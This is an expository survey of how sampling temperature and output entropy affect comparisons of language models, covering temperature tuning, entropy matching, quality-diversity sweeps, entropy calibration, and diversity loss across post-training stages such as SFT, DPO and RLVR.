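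Orly and colleagues explain why the best temperature depends on the number of attempts, k. They start from each question's temperature profile, which is its success rate at each temperature. They define a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of at least one success at its best temperature. A question with a 1% success rate at that temperature has a hardness of about 100.

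With 100 attempts, temperature matters mainly for questions of about that hardness. Suppose a change of temperature doubles the success rate on three questions.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of solving it in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | Almost 100% both times |
| 1% to 2% | 63% to 87% |
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 0.1% to 0.2% |

At either temperature, the model is almost certain to solve the easy question and will almost never solve the hardest one. Orly and colleagues prove that one more attempt adds most to the chance of success when a question's hardness equals k. For k = 100, the benefit of another attempt is above 37% of its maximum only when hardness is between about 32 and 630. The average best temperature varies with hardness, so changing k changes the best temperature by changing which questions most affect the result.

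An evaluator could also spread the attempts over several temperatures. Orly and colleagues calculated the ideal mix, which beat every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Most of that advantage disappeared once they tuned a single temperature to k. They explain why with two difficult questions that have different best temperatures. Splitting the attempts gives each question only half of them at its own best temperature, which helps only if the success rate at that temperature is more than double the rate at a compromise temperature.

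Questions of similar hardness usually share enough good temperatures for a compromise to work. The overlap shrinks as questions get harder, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardness. Orly and colleagues also chose temperatures on question sets with a distorted mix of difficulty and tested them on the original mix. Under moderate distortion, 99% of these choices lost less than 10% of performance. Practice questions therefore don't need to match the real test's difficulty closely, as long as k is the same.

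A comparison can be unfair if some models get more tuning than others. Chen and colleagues compared Codex with two earlier models, taking the best of three temperatures for GPT-Neo and the best of two for GPT-J. Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. If temperature made no difference to a model and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of two scores would be 1.1 points too high on average and the best of ten 3.1 points too high. Choosing the temperature on separate questions removes this inflation, but testing a model at more temperatures still gives it a better chance of reaching its best true performance.

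Best-tuned settings also require a score that everyone wants to maximise, such as accuracy. A survey of a model's opinions has no best result, and an evaluator who tuned the temperature to minimise harmful replies would hide the behaviour under test. For such tests, only the recommended setting makes sense.

### Matched entropy

Matching the models' entropies before the comparison removes the difference in overall spread. If the models still behave differently, the evaluator has to look for another cause, such as a different ranking of the answers.

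Suppose one model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 1.30 bits. A second model gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, which have an entropy of 0.57 bits. The evaluator can use bisection to find the temperature that raises the second model's entropy to 1.30 bits. This search starts with one temperature that makes the entropy too low and one that makes it too high, then repeatedly tries the midpoint and keeps the half of the range that contains the matching temperature.

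| Temperature of the second model | Entropy (bits) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | Too low |
| 3 | 1.42 | Too high, so try 2 |
| 2 | 1.23 | Too low, so try 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.35 | Too high, so try 2.25 |
| 2.25 | 1.30 | Match |

At T = 2.25, the second model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.18, 0.64 and 0.18. It chooses A 18% of the time, up from 5% before the adjustment, while the first model chooses A 60% of the time. Most of the gap remains because the two models prefer different answers.

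*Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) runs the same search separately for each token during training. To save computation, it calculates entropy from only the 512 most likely tokens. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) raised a trained model's sampling temperature during evaluation until its entropy roughly matched the base model's.

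*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) matched entropies to compare three methods of supervised fine-tuning. The model trained with the paper's own method had a mean token entropy of 0.802 over 280,908 token positions, and the other two had 0.906 and 0.938. Lowering the temperatures of those two to 0.93 and 0.91 reduced their entropies to match the first. The test then applied a further temperature to all three models, 0.6 for mathematics and 0.8 for programming. But models that match at one temperature need not match at another. The two invented models above both have 1.30 bits, but multiplying their temperatures by 0.6 leaves them with 0.99 and 0.89 bits. It is safer to match entropies at the settings used in the test.

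The evaluator also has to decide which entropy to match, because matching one measure does not equalise the other. In the long reinforcement learning run that Wu and colleagues studied, average token entropy rose while answer entropy fell, so matching token entropy would require lowering the trained model's sampling temperature, and matching answer entropy would require raising it. Answer entropy is the natural choice for a test of final answers, and token entropy for a test of wording.

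Token entropy also depends on the texts used to measure it. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) uses a fixed set of texts to track a model's entropy during training. The model wrote these texts, one response to each of 64 prompts, before training began. On fixed texts, raising the temperature raises the entropy at every position, so bisection finds a single answer. But the trained model might never write such texts. If the evaluator measures each model on its own output, the texts change with the temperature, and the average entropy may no longer rise steadily.

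*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) warns that the probabilities reported by generation software can differ from those it samples from. The software may report the model's original probabilities, before it applies the temperature. Entropy computed from these would not show the direct effect of temperature, so an evaluator would have to apply the temperature formula separately.

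Some evidence suggests entropy is the right quantity to match. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared models' answers with a target distribution. Changing the meaning of the prompts raised the answers' entropy by 0.6 bits and moved them closer to the target. Changes to spacing, punctuation and prefixes barely raised entropy. Higher temperature gave a similar improvement per unit of added entropy, but never as large an improvement in total. The comparison covered only 20 questions.

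Two distributions can have the same entropy but different shapes. A model that splits evenly between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. A model that gives one answer with probability 0.8 and four others with probability 0.05 each has an entropy of 1.12 bits, even though its most likely answer is far more probable than either of the first model's. Lowering the second model's temperature to 0.93 reduces its entropy to 1 bit and raises the probability of its most likely answer to 0.83. Two samples from the first model then agree 50% of the time, while two from the second agree 70% of the time. An evaluator who assumed that equal entropy meant equal spread would wrongly conclude that spread had nothing to do with this difference in consistency.

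*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports this problem in a real model. At a temperature of about 1.9, the model's text matched its training data in entropy but did not resemble it. The text had lower precision, a measure of how many samples look like real data, and another language model assigned it a lower probability.

Sometimes no usable temperature gives a match. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B to write more varied stories. The ordinary version's stories at T = 1.2 were still less varied than the trained version's at T = 0.8. Raising the ordinary version's temperature much further would risk making its stories incoherent, and the evaluator would then be comparing stories of different quality.

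Matching entropy can also remove an effect that people care about. If post-training makes a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably by concentrating its probability on refusals, raising its temperature to match the base model's entropy undoes part of that improvement. The matched test shows how the models would compare at equal entropy, but it does not measure the safety of the model that people use.

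### A whole range of settings

An evaluator can sample each model at several temperatures, instead of choosing one, and plot its quality against diversity as a curve. If one model has higher quality at every level of diversity, it is better whatever balance a user wants. If the curves cross, one model is better for varied output and the other for reliable output.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) used this method to overturn a series of published results. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a text generator to fool a second network that classifies text as generated or real. Researchers had reported that GANs produced better text than models trained by maximum likelihood, which learn to predict the next token. One standard test used artificial text from a fixed network called the oracle. It scored a model's samples by how improbable they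 were under the oracle, so lower scores were better.

| Model | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, T = 1 | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, T = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, T = 0.001 | 4.58 |

At T = 1, the maximum-likelihood model had the worst score. Lowering its temperature to 0.4 made it score better than every GAN, without further training. The best score came from a temperature so low that the model wrote the same sequence repeatedly, which shows that the test did not measure diversity.

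Caccia and colleagues then added a measure of diversity and swept the temperature. On both the artificial text and real news sentences, the maximum-likelihood model beat the GANs at every level of diversity. Only a related method called cooperative training matched it, and only on the artificial text. The tuning favoured the GANs, because the researchers tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and 50 of the maximum-likelihood model. They also found that entropy dropped sharply as soon as GAN training began. They say the models have different "implicit" temperatures, and argue that the loss of entropy made GANs look better than they were.

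The result still depends on how the evaluator measures quality and diversity. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) applied the same kind of sweep to a newer GAN. The GAN did slightly better than maximum likelihood on a measure that compares numerical summaries of generated and real sentences, but the maximum-likelihood samples seemed more diverse on scores computed with language models. Caccia and colleagues criticized BLEU, a common quality score that counts word sequences shared with reference texts. When they set the temperature so that generated news had the same BLEU score as real news, the generated sentences lacked coherence.

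A temperature sweep also covers only one way of trading diversity for quality. Caccia and colleagues note that applying temperature token by token makes the distribution of sentence beginnings too concentrated. They tried two methods that avoid some of this bias, and both gave a slightly better trade-off. One method discards samples to which the model assigns low probability, but it became exponentially slower as they made it stricter. The other could change diversity only in large jumps.

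#### Equal divergence from the starting model

For models that share a starting point, researchers often plot quality against distance from that starting point instead. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) calls it customary to compare training methods by their win rate, the share of replies that a judge prefers to the starting model's, at a given Kullback–Leibler divergence:

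KL = Σ p_new(reply) × log( p_new(reply) / p_start(reply) )

According to *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a model can earn a high reward by moving very far from its starting point, so the reward alone is weak evidence of the training method's quality. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) treats divergence from the starting model as a rough indicator of lost abilities and of overfitting to the reward, and prefers the method that gains the most reward for the least divergence. *LIRE* (2024) samples each trained model at several temperatures and plots a curve of reward against divergence.

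Some comparisons estimate the divergence with a formula that can greatly overestimate it. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* uses log n − (n − 1)/n as an upper bound on its divergence. Suppose a model has two possible replies, one good and one bad, each with a probability of 0.5. Always choosing the good one produces a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, and the divergence can't exceed that however large n is. For n = 16 the formula gives 1.84. An evaluator who used it would think best-of-n needs much more divergence to reach its reward than it does.

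Models with equal divergence from their starting point can also differ in spread. For a model with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, halving the temperature produces a divergence of 0.13 bits. Swapping the first two probabilities produces 0.30 bits and leaves the entropy unchanged. Divergence combines sharpening and changed preferences, so an evaluator cannot use it to determine which one improved the score. It also does not help compare two base models of different sizes, because neither is the starting point of the other.

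#### Probabilities instead of samples

When the possible answers are short and known in advance, the evaluator can read their probabilities directly. For single-token answers, the evaluator can calculate the result at every temperature from one set of probabilities, without sampling error.

Parikh used this approach on open models whose base versions often failed to give a one-word answer. Among about six common answers to each prompt, the base models ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. They looked much less conventional in their sampled text than in their probabilities. The method works less well for long replies, because an evaluator cannot list every possible reply.

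### Services that restrict temperature

Most of these methods assume that the evaluator can set the temperature, which many commercial services no longer allow. Parikh reached the 105 models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to whichever provider hosts a model. Parikh counted a route as applying the temperature setting if requesting T = 0 lowered the share of distinct answers by at least five percentage points. 47 of the 105 routes failed this test, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. Some of the 47 may still apply the setting, because a model that nearly always repeats itself has too few distinct answers for the share to fall that far.

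The providers' rules explain much of this. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that temperature, top-p and top-k "are no longer supported and will be ignored". (Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens.) OpenRouter gives the same notice for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer's 2026 post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, cites Anthropic's own guide, under which any non-default value causes an error.

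If a service ignores a setting without returning an error, the evaluator may not notice and may publish the setting as if it had been applied. Pan and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for their commercial models, which include Claude Sonnet 5. If the service they used handled the request as OpenRouter describes, the setting had no effect on that model.

OpenAI's restrictions vary by model. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano got an error stating that the model accepts only the default of 1. A 2026 thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, reports that several newer models accept temperature and top-p when reasoning is turned off. Probabilities can also be unavailable. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error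 stating that reasoning models do not support them, though one user still got some from GPT-5.1.

Turning reasoning off to regain control of the temperature can change a model's answers more than the temperature does. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off. Their answers averaged 1.54 bits of unusualness with the services' default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off, and 22 of the 25 were more conventional by default. Pan and colleagues found that reasoning raised the share of questions on which GPT-OSS-120B earned full credit by 12.9 percentage points, while lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changed it by only 0.18 points. Two models at the same temperature are therefore not under the same conditions if only one reasons before answering.

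Many services also hide the reasoning text, so an evaluator cannot measure token entropy over everything the model wrote. The evaluator can still measure answer entropy, which requires only the final answers. If one of two models is open, the evaluator can measure the closed model's answer entropy as served and adjust the open model's temperature to match it. If both are closed, the evaluator cannot match their entropy or run a temperature sweep, and can only compare the models as served and report how varied each one's answers were.

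## How output spread changes with model size and training stage

The evidence only partly supports the assumption, often made by researchers, that language models get sharper as they get larger and go through post-training. Larger base models are still too spread out when they write long texts, some training stages increase variety, and reinforcement learning has no consistent effect on token entropy. An evaluator therefore cannot reliably tell which model is sharper without measuring entropy.

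### Entropy calibration

A base model learns to predict human text, so human text provides a standard for how spread out its outputs should be. Log loss is the average of −log₂ p over the tokens of a human-written text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token based on the tokens before it. Entropy is the same average over text that the model writes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model entropy calibrated if the two are equal. A model's text tends to be incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

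Suppose human writers continue a sentence with "the" 90% of the time and "a" 10% of the time. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.971 bits and a log loss of 0.796 bits (0.9 × 0.737 + 0.1 × 1.322), so it is too spread out. If writers instead chose "the" 70% of the time and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the model's entropy would be 0.47 bits and its log loss 1.10 bits, so it would be too sharp.

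Like ordinary calibration, entropy calibration is not enough to make a model good, because a good model also needs a low log loss. A model that gave every token the same probability would be entropy-calibrated, since its entropy would equal its log loss, but it would write nonsense.

Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia) with roughly 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems, using 5,000 examples of each, and let it continue each one for up to 1,024 tokens. At each position, they compared the model's entropy with its log loss on the human original. Log loss stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, but entropy kept rising, so the models became increasingly over-spread.

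Cao and colleagues tested whether calibration error, the average gap between entropy and log loss, shrinks as models get larger. They fitted a power law relating this error to the number of parameters, where an exponent of zero means that size makes no difference.

| Models | Text | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Pythia | Wikipedia, stories | About 0 | None |
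| Llama 2, Pythia | Code | About −0.2 | 37% |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Wikipedia, stories | About −0.13 | 26% |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Code | About −0.35 | 55% |

They suspect the newer families improve faster because of changes in pretraining data, especially a late round of training on better and less varied text. They could not check this, because developers of every family except Pythia keep their training details private.

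These exponents describe the gap between entropy and log loss, not entropy itself. Larger models generally predict human text better, so their log loss is lower. If log loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 bits per token and the gap stays at 0.5 bits, entropy falls from 3.5 to 3.0 bits. A large base model can therefore have lower entropy than a small one and still spread its output too widely, relative to human text, by the same amount.

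### Why entropy rises as a text gets longer

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the human text that precedes it. When it generates, it continues its own output, mistakes included, and each mistake makes the text less like anything in the training data. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, first measured the resulting rise in entropy and proved a limit on it. As Cao and colleagues state the result, if a model differs from the true distribution of text by ε, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, its entropy at token t can differ from its log loss by as much as

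ε + √(εt)

For ε = 0.01, the formula's upper limit on drift is 0.11 at the first token, 1.01 at the hundredth and 3.17 at the thousandth. A model that is nearly right about each next token can therefore drift a long way over a long text. Better prediction lowers the limit slowly, since dividing ε by 100 divides the main term by only 10. Real models may drift much less than the limit.

Cao and colleagues use a deliberately simple model to explain why scale helps so little. Its training data consist of m tokens drawn from a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. To generate text, it draws tokens at random from those it met in training. If it draws one that occurred only once in the training data, it "derails", and every later token comes from a high-entropy distribution. For large m, the chance of drawing such a token at each step is proportional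 to

m^(1/α − 1)

A larger α means rare tokens make up less of the data. Cao and colleagues measured α as 1.5 for code, which gives an exponent of −0.33, so ten times as much data cuts the chance of derailing by 54%. For stories, α is 1.114 and the same increase cuts it by only 21%. With more data, some tokens that occurred once become familiar, but new tokens that occur once also appear, and in ordinary prose the two effects nearly cancel. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare ideas behave the same way as rare words.

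The predicted exponents are close to the measured ones, but this is weak support for the explanation. There are only three datasets. The formula concerns the amount of training data, and Cao and colleagues apply it to model size by assuming that the two grow together, but Pythia's developers trained every size on the same data. For Wikipedia, α is 0.918, which would mean that more data makes derailing more likely. The formula does not strictly apply there, because it assumes an unlimited vocabulary, over which the probabilities in a power law add up to one only if α is above 1.

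### What instruction tuning does at different sizes

Cao and colleagues also sampled the base models at temperatures of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Lower temperatures reduced entropy but raised log loss, because the models gave less probability to the unusual words that people sometimes write. The temperature at which entropy matched log loss was similar across model sizes. A shared temperature therefore seems to correct large and small base models by about the same amount when they generate long texts.

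Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss, by amounts that varied with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models lost more entropy than smaller ones, and the largest ended up too sharp. The pattern did not hold consistently in other families, and Cao and colleagues say that explaining it would require more controlled tuning experiments. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a large and a small instruction-tuned model differ in spread as their base versions did.

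Lowering a model's entropy does not have to raise its log loss. Braverman and colleagues showed that raising the probabilities of whole texts to a suitable power calibrates a model without making its log loss worse, though nobody can compute the resulting probabilities exactly for a real model. Cao and colleagues proved that an approximation would also work. It adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to how much entropy the rest of the text would have after that token. This is also impractical, because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token.

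### Size and final answers

On mathematics questions, larger models can have clearly less spread in their outputs. Wu and colleagues measured three sizes of a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged over five problem sets.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 54.5% | 0.44 | 1.30 |
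| 7 billion | 69.2% | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 14 billion | 75.4% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Much of the fall in answer entropy probably comes from the rise in accuracy. Each question has one right answer, so a model that finds it more often will give less varied answers even without sharpening.

The pattern does not hold between models with different training. Compared with the 14-billion-parameter model in the table, the larger base model Qwen2.5-32B had lower token entropy (0.18) but much higher answer entropy (1.61). On survey questions, which have no right answer, entropy can rise with size, as a later section describes.

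### Early evidence on RLHF

Early research on training stages focused on RLHF. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at T = 1 and measured three kinds of diversity. Lexical diversity counts distinct word sequences. Semantic diversity is the average distance between numerical representations of the summaries' meanings. For logical diversity, they used a classifier that predicts whether sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other.

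Kirk and colleagues found that a model's summaries of a given post had much lower lexical and semantic diversity after RLHF than after SFT, but about the same logical diversity. They saw the same trends in Meta's OPT models at several sizes. But in initial tests on general instructions, they found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that their measures suit short texts better than long ones, and note that RLHF models write longer replies, which can distort the scores.

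They also tried to preserve variety by strengthening the penalty that keeps the RLHF model close to the more varied SFT model, but variety fell. Their main comparison started with the SFT model, so it could not measure how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model.

### Thirteen checkpoints of one model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from three lines of training, starting from the base model.

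- The Think line learns to reason before it answers. Its SFT stage uses about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, and DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
- The Instruct line answers directly. It goes through the same three stages, but its SFT examples come from a wider range of sources.
- The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

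The 15 tasks included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 replies per prompt at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95, removed any reasoning text, and measured the semantic diversity of what remained. Semantic diversity differs from output entropy, but both fall when replies concentrate on one meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

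| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7% | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines lost similar amounts of diversity overall, but at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues argue that training on examples from only two teachers narrowed the Think model's outputs so much during SFT that DPO had little diversity left to remove. The Instruct model had more diversity after SFT, and DPO then removed much of it.

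However, the Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of its diversity in its own SFT, rather than from the base model. The second round of SFT reduced the loss to 38%, so it made the model's outputs more varied. Karouzos and colleagues think the broader data are the likely reason, but acknowledge that retraining an already narrowed model may have effects of its own. The two sets of examples also differ in whether they include reasoning. The comparison shows that SFT can narrow or widen a model's outputs, but not which difference in the training caused this.

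The changes behind these averages also vary widely by task. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 8% of the diversity on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 73% on the programming test HumanEval. DPO removed 63% on CRUXEval, which asks about the behaviour of short programs, but added 21% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning then removed 37% on GSM8K. Karouzos and colleagues write that SFT removed more diversity from the Think line than from the Instruct line on all 15 tasks, but by their scores the Instruct line lost more on IFEval and WildBench.

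RL-Zero may have kept so much variety partly because it changed the model less. The base model answered 56% of GSM8K questions correctly under greedy decoding, the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, and the final Think model about 93%. But a large gain in accuracy does not always reduce variety. One RL-Zero model that trained for longer on code raised its pass@1 on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its semantic diversity there was slightly higher than the base model's.

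Whether diversity rises or falls also depends on how it is measured. On story writing, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The Think model's stories were more similar in meaning but more varied in wording, so an evaluator who counted only distinct word sequences would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

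#### Turning reasoning off

To test whether reasoning first made the Think models' final answers less varied, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning passage so that the models would answer directly. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss is in the models' weights rather than the format of their replies.

Their scores support this on most tasks but not on summaries. On the Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning raised the final Think model's semantic diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On two sets of news articles, diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167. The summaries also got worse. On the Reddit posts, a judging model preferred them to human-written ones 13% of the time, down from 38%. The extra variety may come largely from bad summaries, but skipping the reasoning did bring some variety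 back.

#### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

A model that makes fewer mistakes will often produce less varied replies, because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate this effect from a real loss of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured semantic diversity over all 16 replies, then over only the correct ones. If diversity also falls among the correct replies, fewer errors cannot fully explain the drop.

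On GSM8K, the diversity of all replies fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct replies, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085, which is about 70% as large as the overall drop. The final model's correct replies explain the solution in more similar ways than the base model's do.

Karouzos and colleagues report shares of 83% for IFEval (which tests whether replies follow formatting instructions), 57% to 64% for the three mathematics tests, 38% for the programming test MBPP and under 10% for HumanEval. The shares are higher when calculated from their scores for the final Think model alone, including 65% for MBPP, so the percentages depend on which checkpoints are counted.

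The HumanEval figure is especially uncertain. The calculation needs at least two correct replies to a problem, and the base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts. Its score for correct replies therefore uses at most 23 problems, while the post-trained models' scores cover nearly the whole test. The other tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. The base model's correct replies come disproportionately from easy problems, which may allow more or fewer different solutions than hard ones.

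Less variety also reduces the benefit of majority voting, in which the evaluator takes the most common answer from several attempts. On a set of algebra problems, the final Think model without reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both had an accuracy of about 49%. Voting over 16 attempts added 7 percentage points for the Think model and 15 for the RL-Zero model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of RL-Zero's correct replies. Answer entropy among the incorrect replies would be a more direct explanation, because voting helps when the wrong answers are scattered, and varied correct replies to an algebra problem still count as votes for the same answer.

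#### The effect of the chosen temperature

Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at the same settings to keep the comparison controlled. The shared temperature was 0.6, but Olmo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, so its replies were less varied than usual. The team then reran the base model at its recommended settings, and its average semantic diversity was 0.368, compared with 0.323 at the shared settings, a difference of 11%. Lexical diversity differed by 18% and logical diversity by 3%.

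The shared setting therefore cannot explain the drop in diversity after SFT, and may have understated it. The Think model's average diversity after SFT was 0.120, 63% below the base model's score at the shared setting and 67% below the base model's score at the recommended setting.

The check does not isolate the effect of temperature, because the recommended settings also lower top-p from 0.95 to 0.7, which counteracts the higher temperature. On one set of news articles, the base model's output was less varied at the recommended settings. Karouzos and colleagues also did not rerun the post-trained models, so the check does not show whether a higher temperature would restore the variety those models lost. The next section covers that question.

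### Token entropy and answer entropy after RLVR

Wu and colleagues compared five models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, including ProRL-1.5B from the long run described earlier, with their starting models. The training always lowered answer entropy but had no consistent effect on token entropy.

| Model after RLVR | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
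| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% to 65.4% | 0.44 to 0.52 | 1.30 to 0.66 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% to 75.2% | 0.37 to 0.23 | 0.75 to 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% to 74.7% | 0.37 to 0.16 | 0.75 to 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4% to 79.6% | 0.33 to 0.14 | 0.54 to 0.38 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% to 61.3% | 0.18 to 0.29 | 1.61 to 0.61 |

AceReason-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B started from the same model, but Skywork ended with lower token entropy and higher answer entropy than AceReason on all five problem sets. Changes in response length do not explain why token entropy rose in both ProRL and DAPO-32B, because ProRL's average response shrank from 10,422 tokens to 6,479, while DAPO-32B's grew from 1,426 to 4,989.

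Even answer entropy can rise as a model learns to give correct answers. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to the right one. If training multiplies the odds of the right answer by nine, the two become equally likely, and entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. A second ninefold increase in the odds raises the right answer's probability to 0.9 and returns entropy to 0.47 bits. Training can therefore raise entropy on questions where the model starts out confidently wrong and lower it on questions where the model starts out undecided.

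Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found a regular relation between token entropy and performance during training:

R = −a × e^H + b

R is the test score, H is the token entropy, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the results. With invented values of a = 20 and b = 80, the score rises from 26 to 47 as entropy falls from 1 to 0.5, then to 60 at zero entropy, where it can improve no further. The second half of the fall raises the score less than the first. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model gains performance by losing entropy.

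ProRL and DAPO-32B do not fit this relation, since their accuracy and token entropy rose together. Cui and colleagues derived it from training runs without any measures to maintain entropy, whereas ProRL's training included several measures to prevent entropy collapse, and the DAPO method makes it easier for training to raise the probability of unlikely tokens. The relation therefore seems to hold for one way of carrying out RLVR, rather than for every model that gains accuracy.

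### Which changes are regular

The most consistent change is that answer entropy falls after RLVR. Wu and colleagues found this in all 25 combinations of trained model and problem set, but all 25 involve mathematics, where correct answers to the same problem match. Semantic diversity also fell consistently in Olmo 3. Both the Think and Instruct lines ended with less of it than the base model on all 15 tasks, though this result covers only one model family at one size.

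The contribution of each stage is much less predictable because it depends on the training data, the task and how much variety the earlier stages left. Token entropy can rise or fall after RLVR, and lexical diversity can rise while semantic diversity falls. Larger base models predict text better, which gives some reason to expect them to have lower entropy, but instruction tuning can change the difference between sizes by an amount that varies between model families. Evaluators therefore need to measure both models on the task in question to know which has the sharper output distribution.

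## Whether a temperature change can undo post-training

If post-training sharpened a model's next-token probabilities by the same factor everywhere and changed nothing else, a single higher temperature would restore the base model exactly, including the variety that models such as Olmo 3 lose in post-training. For example, a model sharpened as if by T = 0.4 would match its base version at T = 2.5, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. Some results are consistent with this, mostly those that compare probabilities over a short list of options. But when models write freely, raising the temperature has not restored the base model's behaviour.

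### Gender bias at a lower temperature

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how strongly Anthropic's early models linked occupations to gender. They used 76 occupations and 12 pairs of words such as "lady" and "gentleman", and computed the probability that a model would complete "For work, the lady is a" with each occupation. The bias for one occupation is

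B = average over the 12 pairs of ln( P(occupation | female word) / P(occupation | male word) )

The overall score is the average size of B across the occupations, ignoring its sign. A model with no gender associations scores zero.

RLHF models scored higher than the context-distilled models they were trained from. Context-distilled models are pretrained models further trained to respond as if they had just read example dialogues with a helpful assistant. When Bai and colleagues lowered the temperature of the context-distilled models to about 0.6, the scores became very similar. Their explanation is that RLHF lowers entropy, and that a lower temperature multiplies log-ratios by roughly 1/T. If "nurse" is four times as probable after "lady" as after "gentleman" at T = 1, the ratio rises to about ten at T = 0.6. The scaling is only approximate because the score compares probabilities after two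 prompts, and each prompt's probabilities are renormalized separately when the temperature changes.

Among the RLHF models, the bias score also grew with model size. Bai and colleagues think this is most likely because they trained larger models with RLHF for longer, which lowered those models' entropy further. Without that information, an evaluator could easily have reported that larger models are inherently more biased.

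Two models can have the same average score but quite different biases, so Bai and colleagues also plotted the bias for each occupation before and after RLHF. The biases before and after were very strongly correlated, which suggests that RLHF exaggerated existing associations more than it created new ones. However, the researchers had to reword the test first, because in an earlier version RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to complete sentences such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. The match at T = 0.6 therefore concerns the choice of occupation and doesn't cover this change in how the models talk about gender.

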